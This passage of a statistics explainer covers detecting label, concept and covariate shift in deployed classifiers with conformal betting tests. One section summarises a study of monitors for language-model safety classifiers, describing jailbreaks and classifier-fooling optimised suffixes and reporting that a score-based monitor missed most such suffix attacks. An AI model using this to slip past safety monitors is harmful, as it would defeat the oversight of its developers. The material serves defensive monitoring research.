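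A developer who knows the labelling probabilities can correct for them in two ways. One is to discard labels at random so that every digit has the same chance of being included. In the example, the test would use one in ten of the labelled unsure digits, which leaves a random 5% sample. The other is to rank unsure 7s only against each other, and do the same for the remaining 7s. This uses every label, but it would miss a change that only turned some ordinary 7s into unsure ones.

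Neither repair helps with inputs that had no chance of getting a label. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it approved the loan. In *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, a system learns the right answer only if that answer was on its own list of possible answers. Under that rule, if a new scanner makes the classifier mistake some 7s for 1s and leave 7 off its list, those 7s never get a label and never enter the test. To detect changes among borrowers it would normally reject, the bank would have to approve a few of them at random.

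### Wrong labels

When some labels are wrong, the test compares the images that annotators called 7s, some of which are really 1s. Random mistakes at a constant rate therefore weaken the test's protection against label shift. Suppose annotators label 2% of the 1s as 7s and 2% of the 7s as 1s. If the digits are equally common, 98% of the recorded 7s are real. If 7s fall to 10% of the stream, only 84% are, because there are now nine times as many 1s as 7s. The recorded 7s now look different as a group, even though the appearance of real 1s and 7s hasn't changed.

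A change of annotators can look like a concept shift even when the class proportions stay the same, as in the earlier example of sloppy 7s read as 1s. If the new annotator misreads the sloppiest tenth of the 7s, 9% of the recorded 1s are sloppy 7s. To find the cause of an alarm, the developer can mix old and new images at random and have the new annotator label them all without knowing which are which. If the old and new images still differ when one annotator has labeled them all, the difference comes from the images.

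*Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) deals with programs that predict whether a software change will introduce a defect. It cites discovery delays of one day to more than 11 years, with medians usually close to 90 days or less. Waiting years for a label is impractical, so a change counts as clean if nobody has found a defect in it after a set period, such as 90 days. This rule inevitably mislabels changes whose defects are found later.

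If the developer later corrects the old labels, the old "clean" changes will contain few hidden defects while the recent ones still contain many. The test may then detect a difference between the two groups that comes only from the corrections. It is safer to use each label as it stood after 90 days, even if a better one is now available. The false "clean" labels then affect old and new examples alike, as long as people keep searching for defects with the same effort.

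### Ranking within the predicted class

If nobody supplies labels, you can rank each example among those with the same predicted class, but this can raise a false alarm when only the class proportions change. Suppose classes A and B are equally common and the classifier gets 10% of each wrong. If A then falls to 20% of the stream and neither class changes in appearance, the share of examples predicted as A that are actually B rises from 10% to about 31%.

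| | A is 50% of the stream | A is 20% of the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted A, really A | 45% | 18% |
| Predicted A, really B | 5% | 8% |
| Share of predicted As that are As | 90% | 69% |
| Share of predicted Bs that are Bs | 90% | 97% |

The examples predicted as A are a mixture of correctly classified As and misclassified Bs, and label shift has changed the proportions. How much this matters depends on the score. In the worst case, every misclassified B scores higher than every correctly classified A. In that case, if the history is long, a bettor with e = 1 who bets only on the predicted As reaches 100 after about 90 of them, or 350 examples of the stream. This would be a false alarm for anyone looking for concept shift.

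A better classifier reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the classifier mislabels 1% of each class, the share of predicted As that are truly As falls only from 99% to 96%. In the same worst case, the best straight-line bet needs about 18,000 examples from the stream.

The test is still valid with predicted classes in place of true labels, but it tests a different null hypothesis. The method works for any feature with finitely many values, including the predicted class. If the classifier stays fixed, the null hypothesis is that inputs with the same predicted class are interchangeable, or roughly that P(X|Ŷ) stays the same, where Ŷ is the predicted class. This hypothesis concerns only the inputs, and it allows the share assigned to A to vary as long as the mix of inputs within that share stays the same.

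A concept shift can also leave this hypothesis true. The rule "bar means 7" puts all barred digits in one predicted class and all plain digits in the other. If the score depends only on the bar, ranking within the predicted class fails to reveal that 1s have acquired crossbars, just as grouping by the bar did earlier.

### Monitoring inputs or confidence

Other monitors do without classes altogether. They track the inputs or, more often, a single number computed from each input, such as the classifier's confidence. The tests that Liu and colleagues developed work this way, and their null hypothesis is that the distribution of this number stays the same. As in the earlier example where label shift and concept shift each raised the share of barred digits to 15.5%, an alarm doesn't show which one occurred, because the distribution of inputs mixes the classes:

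P(X) = Σ P(y) P(X|y)

The two shifts can also cancel out. If 7s go from 50% to 75% of the crossbar stream while the share of 7s with a bar falls from 20% to 14%, 11% of all digits still have a bar. A monitor that counts bars would miss both the concept shift and the label shift.

Inputs alone can sometimes rule out pure label shift. Suppose 2% of the 1s and 20% of the 7s have a bar. As long as those rates hold, any mixture of the two will have bars on between 2% and 20% of its digits. If 30% of the digits in the stream have a bar, the 1s, the 7s or both must have started to look different. If the share is between 2% and 20%, label shift remains a possible explanation.

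### Estimating the new class proportions

Some methods estimate the new class proportions without any new labels. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that used to find pneumonia in 0.1% of chest X-rays and now finds it in 5%. The aim is to estimate how common the disease really is.

Their method needs only the classifier's error rates on old labelled data and its answers on new data. In the example with 10% error, if a is the true share of As, the share of examples predicted as A is

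0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

If the classifier now answers A for 26% of examples, a is 0.2. With more classes, there is one such equation for each predicted class, and the method solves them together. The equations have a unique solution if the classifier's answers distinguish all the classes. Every class in the new data must also occur in the old data.

The calculation depends on P(X|Y) staying the same, because the old error rates apply only in that case. Lipton and colleagues state this and say that the task is impossible without some assumption about what has changed. Suppose A still makes up half of the stream, but a new scanner makes the classifier recognise only 42% of As instead of 90%. It then answers A for 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 26% of examples, and the method again gives an estimate of 20% for A's share. A developer who adjusted the classifier for rarer As would make it miss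 even more of them.

The experiments don't test the method's assumption that P(X|Y) stays the same, because they simulate label shift by resampling images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which changes only the class proportions. The good results therefore show how well the method works when that assumption is true.

The data can contradict the assumption. If the classifier predicted A for only 5% of the examples in the stream, the equation would give A a share of −6%. Chance can produce a slightly negative value for a rare class in a small sample, but a clearly negative one means the error rates have changed. Lipton and colleagues also suggest a finer check, which is to reweight the old examples to match the estimated proportions and compare their features with those of the new inputs. A large mismatch is evidence against pure label shift, but a close match doesn't rule out a concept shift that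 looks like label shift.

A few labels would show more reliably whether class A has become less common. In a random sample of 50 examples, about 10 would belong to A if its share had fallen to 20%, and about 25 if it were still 50%. A monitor that needs no labels could therefore run all the time and prompt the developer to label a random sample when it raises an alarm. That sample should come from examples that arrive after the alarm, since the earlier ones include those that triggered it.

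### Four safety classifiers

A safety classifier decides whether a text sent to a language model is harmful. Its developers seldom get true labels in time to notice that its accuracy has dropped. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested four classifiers to see whether their scores alone could reveal a shift. Two of them, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small networks trained to sort prompts into harmful and harmless. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are much larger language models that do the same job.

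Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from one of five collections:

- harmful prompts that a language model had paraphrased
- prompts that mix languages
- harmful requests placed inside long, harmless texts
- real jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety rules
- harmful prompts with a suffix that a search program had optimised to fool a classifier

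The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. It used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Leong set the alarm threshold from 50 unshifted streams. Every combination had 20 random repetitions, for a total of 800 runs.

All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm, but 68 did so before the shift. In 694 runs, or 86.8%, the alarm came at the right time and a matching stream without a shift raised no alarm. The average delay in these runs was 40 prompts when the monitor compared 100 scores at a time and 46 when it compared 200. False alarm rates on the unshifted streams were 2.0% for Text-Moderation, 3.0% for Llama Guard, 8.0% for ShieldGemma and 9.5% for DeBERTa. These streams shared prompts with the streams used to set the thresholds, so the rates are not an independent check.

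The result is weak evidence about concept shift. Leong acknowledges that the first 500 prompts are harmless and the shifted ones mostly harmful, so the class proportions change at the same time as the wording. A classifier that works well gives harmful prompts high scores, so the monitor would raise an alarm even if harmful prompts looked the same as before. In the long texts, the monitor mostly detected the harmless text around the harmful part, because the program cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from 200 of the 300 examples.

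A confidence monitor can miss a shift when the new inputs fool the classifier. In a smaller experiment, Leong streamed the harmless prompts, followed by 22 prompts whose suffixes had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa gave most of the 22 scores close to those of harmless prompts, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. This kind of concept shift is especially damaging because the classifier mistakes the new prompts for harmless ones, and the monitor relies on that classifier's scores. But with only 22 examples, the experiment can't show how common such failures are.

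The false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong replaced the harmless prompts with a mixture that also included computer code, creative writing and longer conversations. Setting the threshold again on a representative sample brought it down to 2.6%. A new mix of harmless prompts is a change in P(X|Y) by the definition used here, but few developers would want an alarm for it.

Leong also tried a betting test that compares each new score with the same 500 harmless reference scores. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of the unshifted streams for every classifier. Leong says the formal guarantee hasn't been proved for a reused reference set, and the low rates don't make up for the missing proof. False alarms with a fixed reference set usually happen because the set differs by chance from the traffic. That couldn't happen here because Leong drew the unshifted streams from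 the same 500 scores.

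## Does an alarm mean that the classifier has become worse?

An alarm from the concept-shift test is evidence that some class has started to look different, but the classifier may not make more mistakes as a result. A classifier divides the possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and gives the same answer everywhere within a region. The error rate for a class therefore changes only if a different share of its inputs falls outside the region for that class.

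Suppose a classifier tells 1s from 7s by their width alone. Widths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 for 1s and 14 for 7s, and the classifier answers 7 for anything wider than 12. It misclassifies 2.3% of each digit. The table shows what happens if the 7s change, assuming the test uses width as its score and has a long history for comparison. The last column is for the best possible bettor, who knows both distributions.

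| Average width of 7s | 7s misclassified | Average p-value of a new 7 | 7s needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (no change) | 2.3% | 0.50 | |
| 16 | 0.003% | 0.92 | 3 |
| 13.5 | 6.7% | 0.36 | 37 |

Making the 7s much wider sets off the alarm almost at once, even though it almost eliminates the classifier's mistakes on them. Making the 7s slightly narrower nearly triples the mistakes, but the alarm takes about twelve times as long to go off.

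A change can do harm while hardly affecting the ranks. Suppose a spam filter blocks every message that scores above 0.50, and 5% of spam scores between 0.50 and 0.51. If senders find a wording that lowers every score by 0.01, that 5% gets through. If no other interval of that width holds more than 5% of spam, the average p-value moves by at most 0.05, and even the best straight-line bettor needs about 300 spam messages to reach 100.

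### Harmful and benign shifts

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas call a shift harmful if it raises a chosen measure of error by more than a tolerance set in advance, and benign otherwise. They argue that alarms should depend on whether a shift is harmful, because needless alarms cause delays and expense. They also argue that conformal test martingales do not distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. Their evidence comes from ordinary martingales on streams in which only the class proportions change.

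The streams contain two classes, which form round, overlapping clouds of points. The classifier is the best possible one for a source in which class 1 makes up 25% of examples. It misclassifies about 33% of class 1 and 6% of class 0, so its overall error rate is about 0.061 + 0.265 × (share of class 1). This formula gives the error rates in the table.

| Share of class 1 in the stream | Error rate | Result over 50 runs |
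|---|---|---|
| 75% from the start | 26% | Capital does not grow |
| 25% for 100 examples, then 75% | 13%, then 26% | Few runs raise an alarm |
| 10% to 45% in small steps | 9% to 18% | Weak detection |
| 50% to 85% in small steps | 19% to 29% | Much the same as in the row above |
| 10% to 90% in large steps | 9% to 30% | Consistent detection |

Podkopaev and Ramdas count the third stream as benign and the fourth as harmful. The third stream ends 5.3 points worse than the source, slightly over their tolerance of 5, but its average error rate is only about 13%. Yet the capital behaves similarly in both streams, even though they chose a score meant to reflect performance, which gives 1 to every correctly classified example and less to the others.

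Part of the trouble is that these martingales use no data from the source. In both slow streams, the share of class 1 rises by 35 percentage points over 600 examples, so a test that compares each stream only with its own past finds changes of similar size. The first stream is exchangeable, so no valid test of exchangeability could detect anything in it. Starting the test with a few thousand labelled examples from the source would help in all these cases.

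Even then, the capital would measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the harm the change does. A long run of examples can give overwhelming evidence of a change that lowers accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point. Ranking within classes, as a label-conditional test does, doesn't help either. Such a test would correctly raise no alarm on any of the five streams, including those in which the classifier's error rate doubles or triples.

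### Tracking the error rate itself

The alternative that Podkopaev and Ramdas propose is to monitor the error rate directly. Before deployment, the developer uses labelled examples from the source to compute U, an upper limit for the classifier's error rate there. As labels arrive from the stream, the developer keeps updating Lₜ, a lower limit for the error rate on the stream, and raises an alarm as soon as

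Lₜ > U + tolerance

If the shift is benign, this can happen only when one of the two limits is wrong. If U has a 2.5% chance of being wrong and Lₜ has a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the risk of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

Betting can also provide Lₜ. For each candidate error rate m, a bettor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Z − m) after every label, where Z is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and λ is the size of the bet. The game is fair if the true rate is m and unfavourable if the true rate is lower. If the capital reaches 40, the bettor can rule out m and every lower rate, with a 2.5% risk of being wrong. Lₜ is the lowest rate not ruled out.

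In the simulations, U was about 2.5 points above the error rate measured on 1,000 source examples. With a source error rate of 12.7% and a tolerance of 5 points, Lₜ therefore has to pass about 20.2% to raise an alarm. If the error rate on the stream is 26%, this takes about 380 labels with the best bettor. If it is 19%, the classifier is more than 5 points worse than before, but the tracker will almost certainly never raise an alarm.

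This betting limit assumes a constant error rate. For a stream that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a limit on the average error rate since monitoring began, which responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate is 12.7% for 10,000 examples and then jumps to 26%, the average passes 20.2% only after another 13,000 examples. To address this, they start a new test at every example, much as restarted bettors do. This controls the average run length instead of the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

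They tried the tracker on MNIST-C, a set of digitally altered MNIST images, with a small neural network trained on clean digits and a tolerance of 10 points. The alterations included motion blur, zigzag lines drawn across the digit, and translation, which moves the digit within the frame. All of these are concept shifts because they change the images but not the labels. Only translation consistently harmed the network enough to raise an alarm, although it looks like the mildest change to a person.

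A second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with three strengths of artificial fog. The classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the error rate was how often the set left out the right one. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful at a tolerance of 5 points, and fog did less harm when the sets were larger. So the same change in P(X|Y) can be harmful for one use of a classifier and harmless for another.

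An overall error rate can hide damage to a single class, as with the crossed 7s in the NIST test. A developer could instead run ten trackers, one for each digit, and divide the 5% risk among them. By the ROC argument, error rates within a class don't depend on class proportions, so an alarm from one of these trackers would indicate a harmful concept shift. Detection would be slower, though, because each tracker would receive only a tenth of the labels.

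### Where the capital followed the damage

Vovk and colleagues argue the other side in *Retrain or not retrain*. Using the Wine Quality data, they trained programs to predict the ratings of white wines, then tested them on 1,599 other whites and on all 1,599 reds. The best programs were off by about 0.45 of a rating point on average for whites. All of them did significantly worse on reds.

They split the 3,299 white training wines into three parts, trained a predictor on two of them, and ran a bettor on the third, followed by either the whites or the reds in the test set. They repeated this so that each part was held out once. The score was the true rating minus the predicted one. With a random forest, a predictor that averages many decision trees, the capital of all three bettors fell on the white test wines, but began to rise sharply soon after the reds started and reached the 10⁷⁰ mentioned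 earlier.

Capital grew fastest for the multilayer perceptron, a neural network, which also lost the most accuracy on the reds. Vovk and colleagues conclude that their martingales detect a change best "in situations where it matters most". In a separate set of 1,000 simulations, the median alarm at a threshold of 100 came after 55 reds for the perceptron, 70 for the random forest, 92 for a nearest-neighbour predictor and 156 for support vector regression.

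This is encouraging and to be expected, because bad predictions change the ranks when the score is the prediction error. But the comparison covers only four predictors and one change, and it doesn't show that harmful changes produce more capital than harmless ones for the same predictor. A score based on the size of the error, without its sign, can also raise an alarm because a predictor has improved. If all its errors halve, the new p-values cluster on one side and a straight-line bettor gains capital.

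The quickest alarms came from a score that did not involve prediction. It was the distance from a wine's measurements to those of the nearest training wine, ignoring the ratings, and the median alarm came after 29 reds. Vovk and colleagues point out that a predictor can be robust to moderate covariate shift, in which case a score based on its errors will not trigger an alarm and no retraining is necessary. The nearest-distance score would trigger one anyway.

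### Retraining after an alarm

Vovk and colleagues propose that the developer retrain when two of their three bettors reach a capital of 100. If each bettor has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is at most 0.03, so the chance of two or more is at most 1.5%. The three predictors, each trained on part of the data, serve only for monitoring, and users get predictions from a fourth trained on all the data.

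Capital shrinks during a long stable period, so the variable schedule adds a second trigger for later on. The developer also retrains when two of the three Shiryaev–Roberts totals reach the predictor's intended lifespan, say a million examples. In simulations with no change, a single total took 1.1 million examples on average to reach that level, but a quarter of the runs took fewer than 320,000. Retraining at such unpredictable times is awkward if it needs planning, so the fixed schedule sets the date in advance and brings it forward only on strong evidence of change. With a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 for a lifespan of a million, the overall chance of retraining early when nothing has changed is at most 3%.

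Eliades and Papadopoulos use alarms in a similar way on streams of examples, retraining the classifier on newer data once the capital indicates a change. They count any change in the joint distribution as drift, so even a benign shift can trigger retraining.

Retraining after an early alarm can make the classifier worse, because there are few new examples to learn from. If the alarm comes 60 digits after a change, there are about six new images of each digit. A classifier trained on those alone would probably be much worse than the old one, even if the shift had done some harm. Vovk and colleagues suggest running a bettor backwards from the most recent example until it detects a change, then training on the examples it has covered. They did not try this, and a harmless shift would also stop the bettor, so useful older data would be discarded. Keeping a separate capital for each class is a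 simpler way to save data. If only the 7s have changed, the old images of the other nine digits are still good training data.

### When the input causes the label

The discussion so far has assumed that the label causes the input. When the input causes the label (an X→Y domain), a label-conditional alarm is harder to interpret, because covariate shift usually changes P(X|Y) too. The main example in *WATCH* is hospital software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. The example reduces the patient's record to a single input, age.

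Suppose the risk of sepsis is 10% for young patients and 50% for old ones, and that half of all patients are old. Old patients then account for 0.25 / 0.30, or 83%, of sepsis cases. If old patients fall to 20% of all patients while the risk at each age stays the same, they account for 0.10 / 0.18, or 56%, of sepsis cases. Their share of patients without sepsis also falls, from 36% to 12%. A label-conditional test that uses age as its score will detect both changes. A bettor who knew these figures would reach a capital of 100 after about 30 patients.

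Dividing the Kullback–Leibler divergence as before would attribute 80% of the change to P(X|Y) and 20% to P(Y). The arithmetic is right, but the split doesn't identify causes here, because a single change in the mix of patients produced both parts.

The software's risk estimates of 10% and 50% are still as accurate as before. A rule that treats every old patient as a likely case has become more accurate overall, rising from 70% to 82%. But the rule used to catch 83% of sepsis cases and now catches 56%, so a hospital that relied on the 83% figure would have good reason to want an alarm.

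Real records complicate this further because they contain causes of sepsis, such as age, as well as effects, such as fever. The developer could rank patients only against others of the same diagnosis and age, as in the earlier grouping by scanner, but would then need a separate test for changes in the risk of sepsis at each age.

### Reweighting the past

*WATCH* provides a test of that second kind. It uses "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X), and its aim is to ignore changes in P(X) that it can correct for. The correction gives each old example a weight proportional to

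w(x) = (probability of x now) / (probability of x before)

The weighted p-value of a new example is then the total weight of the examples that rank before it, plus a random fraction of the total weight of the examples tied with it, including itself. The weights add up to 1. When the weights are all equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

In the sepsis example, old patients get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and young ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The score is the absolute difference between the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for none) and the predicted risk.

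| Patient | Score | Share of past patients | Share after weighting | Share of new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, no sepsis | 0.1 | 45% | 72% | 72% |
| Old, with or without sepsis | 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Young, sepsis | 0.9 | 5% | 8% | 8% |

An unweighted bettor can profit because far more new patients than past ones score 0.1. After weighting, past patients have the same mix of scores as new ones, and the advantage disappears. If a new strain then raised the risk for young patients from 10% to 30%, the share of patients scoring 0.9 would be 24% instead of the expected 8%, and the weighted bettor would begin to win.

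Nobody knows w(x) in advance, so the method has to estimate it. A second bettor runs in parallel and uses only the inputs, which it compares using a nearest-neighbour score. When its capital passes a set level, the method starts training a small classifier to tell recent inputs from old ones and converts its probabilities into weights. Until then, the main test uses equal weights.

The two capitals also indicate the type of shift. If only the input bettor's capital grows large, the shift was mild and the weights have corrected for it. If only the weighted bettor's does, P(Y|X) has changed. If both do, *WATCH* diagnoses a covariate shift too extreme to correct for, as when a hospital suddenly treats patients far older than any in its data.

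The last diagnosis is unreliable when both kinds of change occur together, as they usually do in a Y→X domain. When 1s acquire crossbars, for example, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change, so both bettors can win and the rule would attribute the alarm to the inputs. Label shift can cause the same error. The rule works best where inputs cause labels and the mechanism changes while the population stays the same.

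### How well the weighted test works

In an experiment with a survey of medical spending, *WATCH* changed the mix of people after 500 test examples. The predictor gave intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the shift, the unweighted intervals contained it more often than before, so the shift was mildly helpful. The ordinary conformal test still raised an alarm, but the weighted one didn't. With CIFAR-10 photographs, the weighted test did not react when some images were slightly too bright, reacted without raising an alarm when the brightness was stronger, and raised an alarm at the strongest level. The CIFAR-10 results are averages of only five runs.

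*WATCH* also compared its detection delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's error tracker after harmful changes in P(Y|X). The next table gives the average delay over 200 runs, measured in number of examples. In the first two columns of results, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, the average run length is 20,000.

| Data | Weighted test | Error tracker | Weighted test, Shiryaev–Roberts | Error tracker, restarted |
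|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

With a strict limit on false alarms, the conformal test raised an alarm three to five times as fast as the tracker. The ordinary unweighted test was just as fast, so the weights do not explain the speed. When the tracker was restarted, the advantage was much smaller, and it disappeared on the bicycle rental data, although the restarted tracker takes far more computation on a long stream. The comparison also favours the conformal test because it uses the size of each error, while the tracker uses only whether the interval missed. However, an alarm from the tracker indicates that the miss rate has risen, which a conformal alarm cannot do.

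Early versions of *WATCH* claimed that the weighted test's p-values are independent for any distribution of the data, as long as the weights are exactly right. The fifth version corrects this. It gives a counterexample with three observations and adds an assumption called bag sufficiency, under which each new observation may depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. If the third observation tends to repeat the first, for example, it carries information about the order of the first two, and therefore about an earlier p-value.

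Independent examples satisfy the assumption, so the correction doesn't change the covariate-shift test or its experiments. Repeated visits by the same patient might not satisfy it. It may matter more in practice that the theorem on independence assumes a comparison set that keeps growing, while the program stops adding examples to save computation once it starts using the weights. A fixed set makes the p-values dependent, as Angelopoulos and colleagues warned.

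### What bad weights do

An older method shows how much depends on the weights. Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, test whether P(Y|X) is the same in two finished collections of labelled data. They use the same kind of weighted p-value but make the p-values independent in a simpler way, by ranking each new example against its own separate batch of old ones. With K new examples and batches of size m, this uses up mK old examples. The test then checks whether the average p-value is suspiciously low:

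T = √(12K) × (0.5 − average p-value)

If nothing has changed and the weights are accurate, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so we reject the hypothesis of no change at the 5% level when T is above 1.645. The score estimates how much more probable the label was, given the input, in the old data than in the new. Hu and Lei prove that, with accurate estimates and enough data, this score can detect any change in P(Y|X). However, the test should be run only once, because repeating it every night would bring back the false alarms that betting avoids.

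Hu and Lei simulated data in which P(X) changed and P(Y|X) did not, and estimated the weights in several ways. Logistic regression and a neural network kept the false alarm rate close to 5%. With a random forest and batches of 50, the rate rose from 22% with 200 new examples to 100% with 5,000. The forest's weights improved slightly with more data, but the test's sensitivity to their remaining errors grew faster. When Hu and Lei kept the random forest's score but used the true weights, the rate fell to about 5%. As in Vovk's test, a poor score only reduces power, but poor weights invalidate the guarantee on false alarms.

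On real data, the choice of method for estimating the weights can reverse the test's result. Hu and Lei divided 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections by air speed and tested whether the other variables predicted noise equally well in both groups. With batches of five, the median p-value over 1,000 random splits was below 0.001 with logistic regression and 0.41 with a neural network. They trust the network more because it was much better at telling the two groups' inputs apart. Users of any weighted test can similarly check how well the classifier used to estimate the weights performs on inputs it was not trained on. Both this check and the estimation need only unlabeled inputs, so scarce labels can be saved for the test itself.

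### What to do after an alarm

For a classifier in a Y→X domain, the most useful combination is the concept capital, the label capital and a tracker for each class's error rate. The table gives a sensible first step for each pattern of alarms.

| Concept alarm | Label alarm | Errors within a class | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No rise | Wait |
| No | Yes | No rise | Count the labels and adjust the class frequencies if they have changed |
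| Yes | No | No rise | Check the equipment and keep the classifier |
| Yes | Yes | No rise | Check the equipment, and try any frequency adjustment on recent labels first |
| Yes | Either | Rise | Check the equipment, then retrain if the change is permanent |
| No | Either | Rise | Assume a concept shift that the score has missed |

In the last row, either the tracker has raised a false alarm or the concept test needs a better score or more time, because an unchanged classifier's error rate within a class can't rise unless P(X|Y) has changed. The second row includes counting the labels because the label capital can also grow when the labels merely arrive in runs, in which case there are no new frequencies to adjust to.

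It is better to check the equipment before retraining the classifier, because cleaning a dirty lens is easier than retraining the classifier to work around it. A laboratory can put a few dozen old slides or forms through the current scanner and compare the images with the original scans. If they differ, the scanner or its software has changed. If they match, the change is more likely to have come from the writers, the patients or the annotators, and new training data may be the only remedy.

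A developer who keeps the classifier after a concept alarm needs to collect labels, because the error tracker usually reacts more slowly, and the lack of an alarm from it is weak evidence at first that the classifier still works. If the classifier misreads 10 of the next 200 labelled 7s, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on 7s is below about 8%. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier is used for.

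In an X→Y domain, the decision depends on the weighted test and the input test instead. An alarm from the input test alone is a reason to wait, provided that the weights pass their check and the hospital can accept the new share of cases that the classifier catches. An alarm from the weighted test alone is a reason to retrain, because the risk for a given patient has probably changed. If both tests raise an alarm, recent outcomes are a better guide than the diagnosis rule. With 200 new outcomes for young patients, a rise in their risk from 10% to 20% would be easy to see, regardless of any change in the mix of ages.
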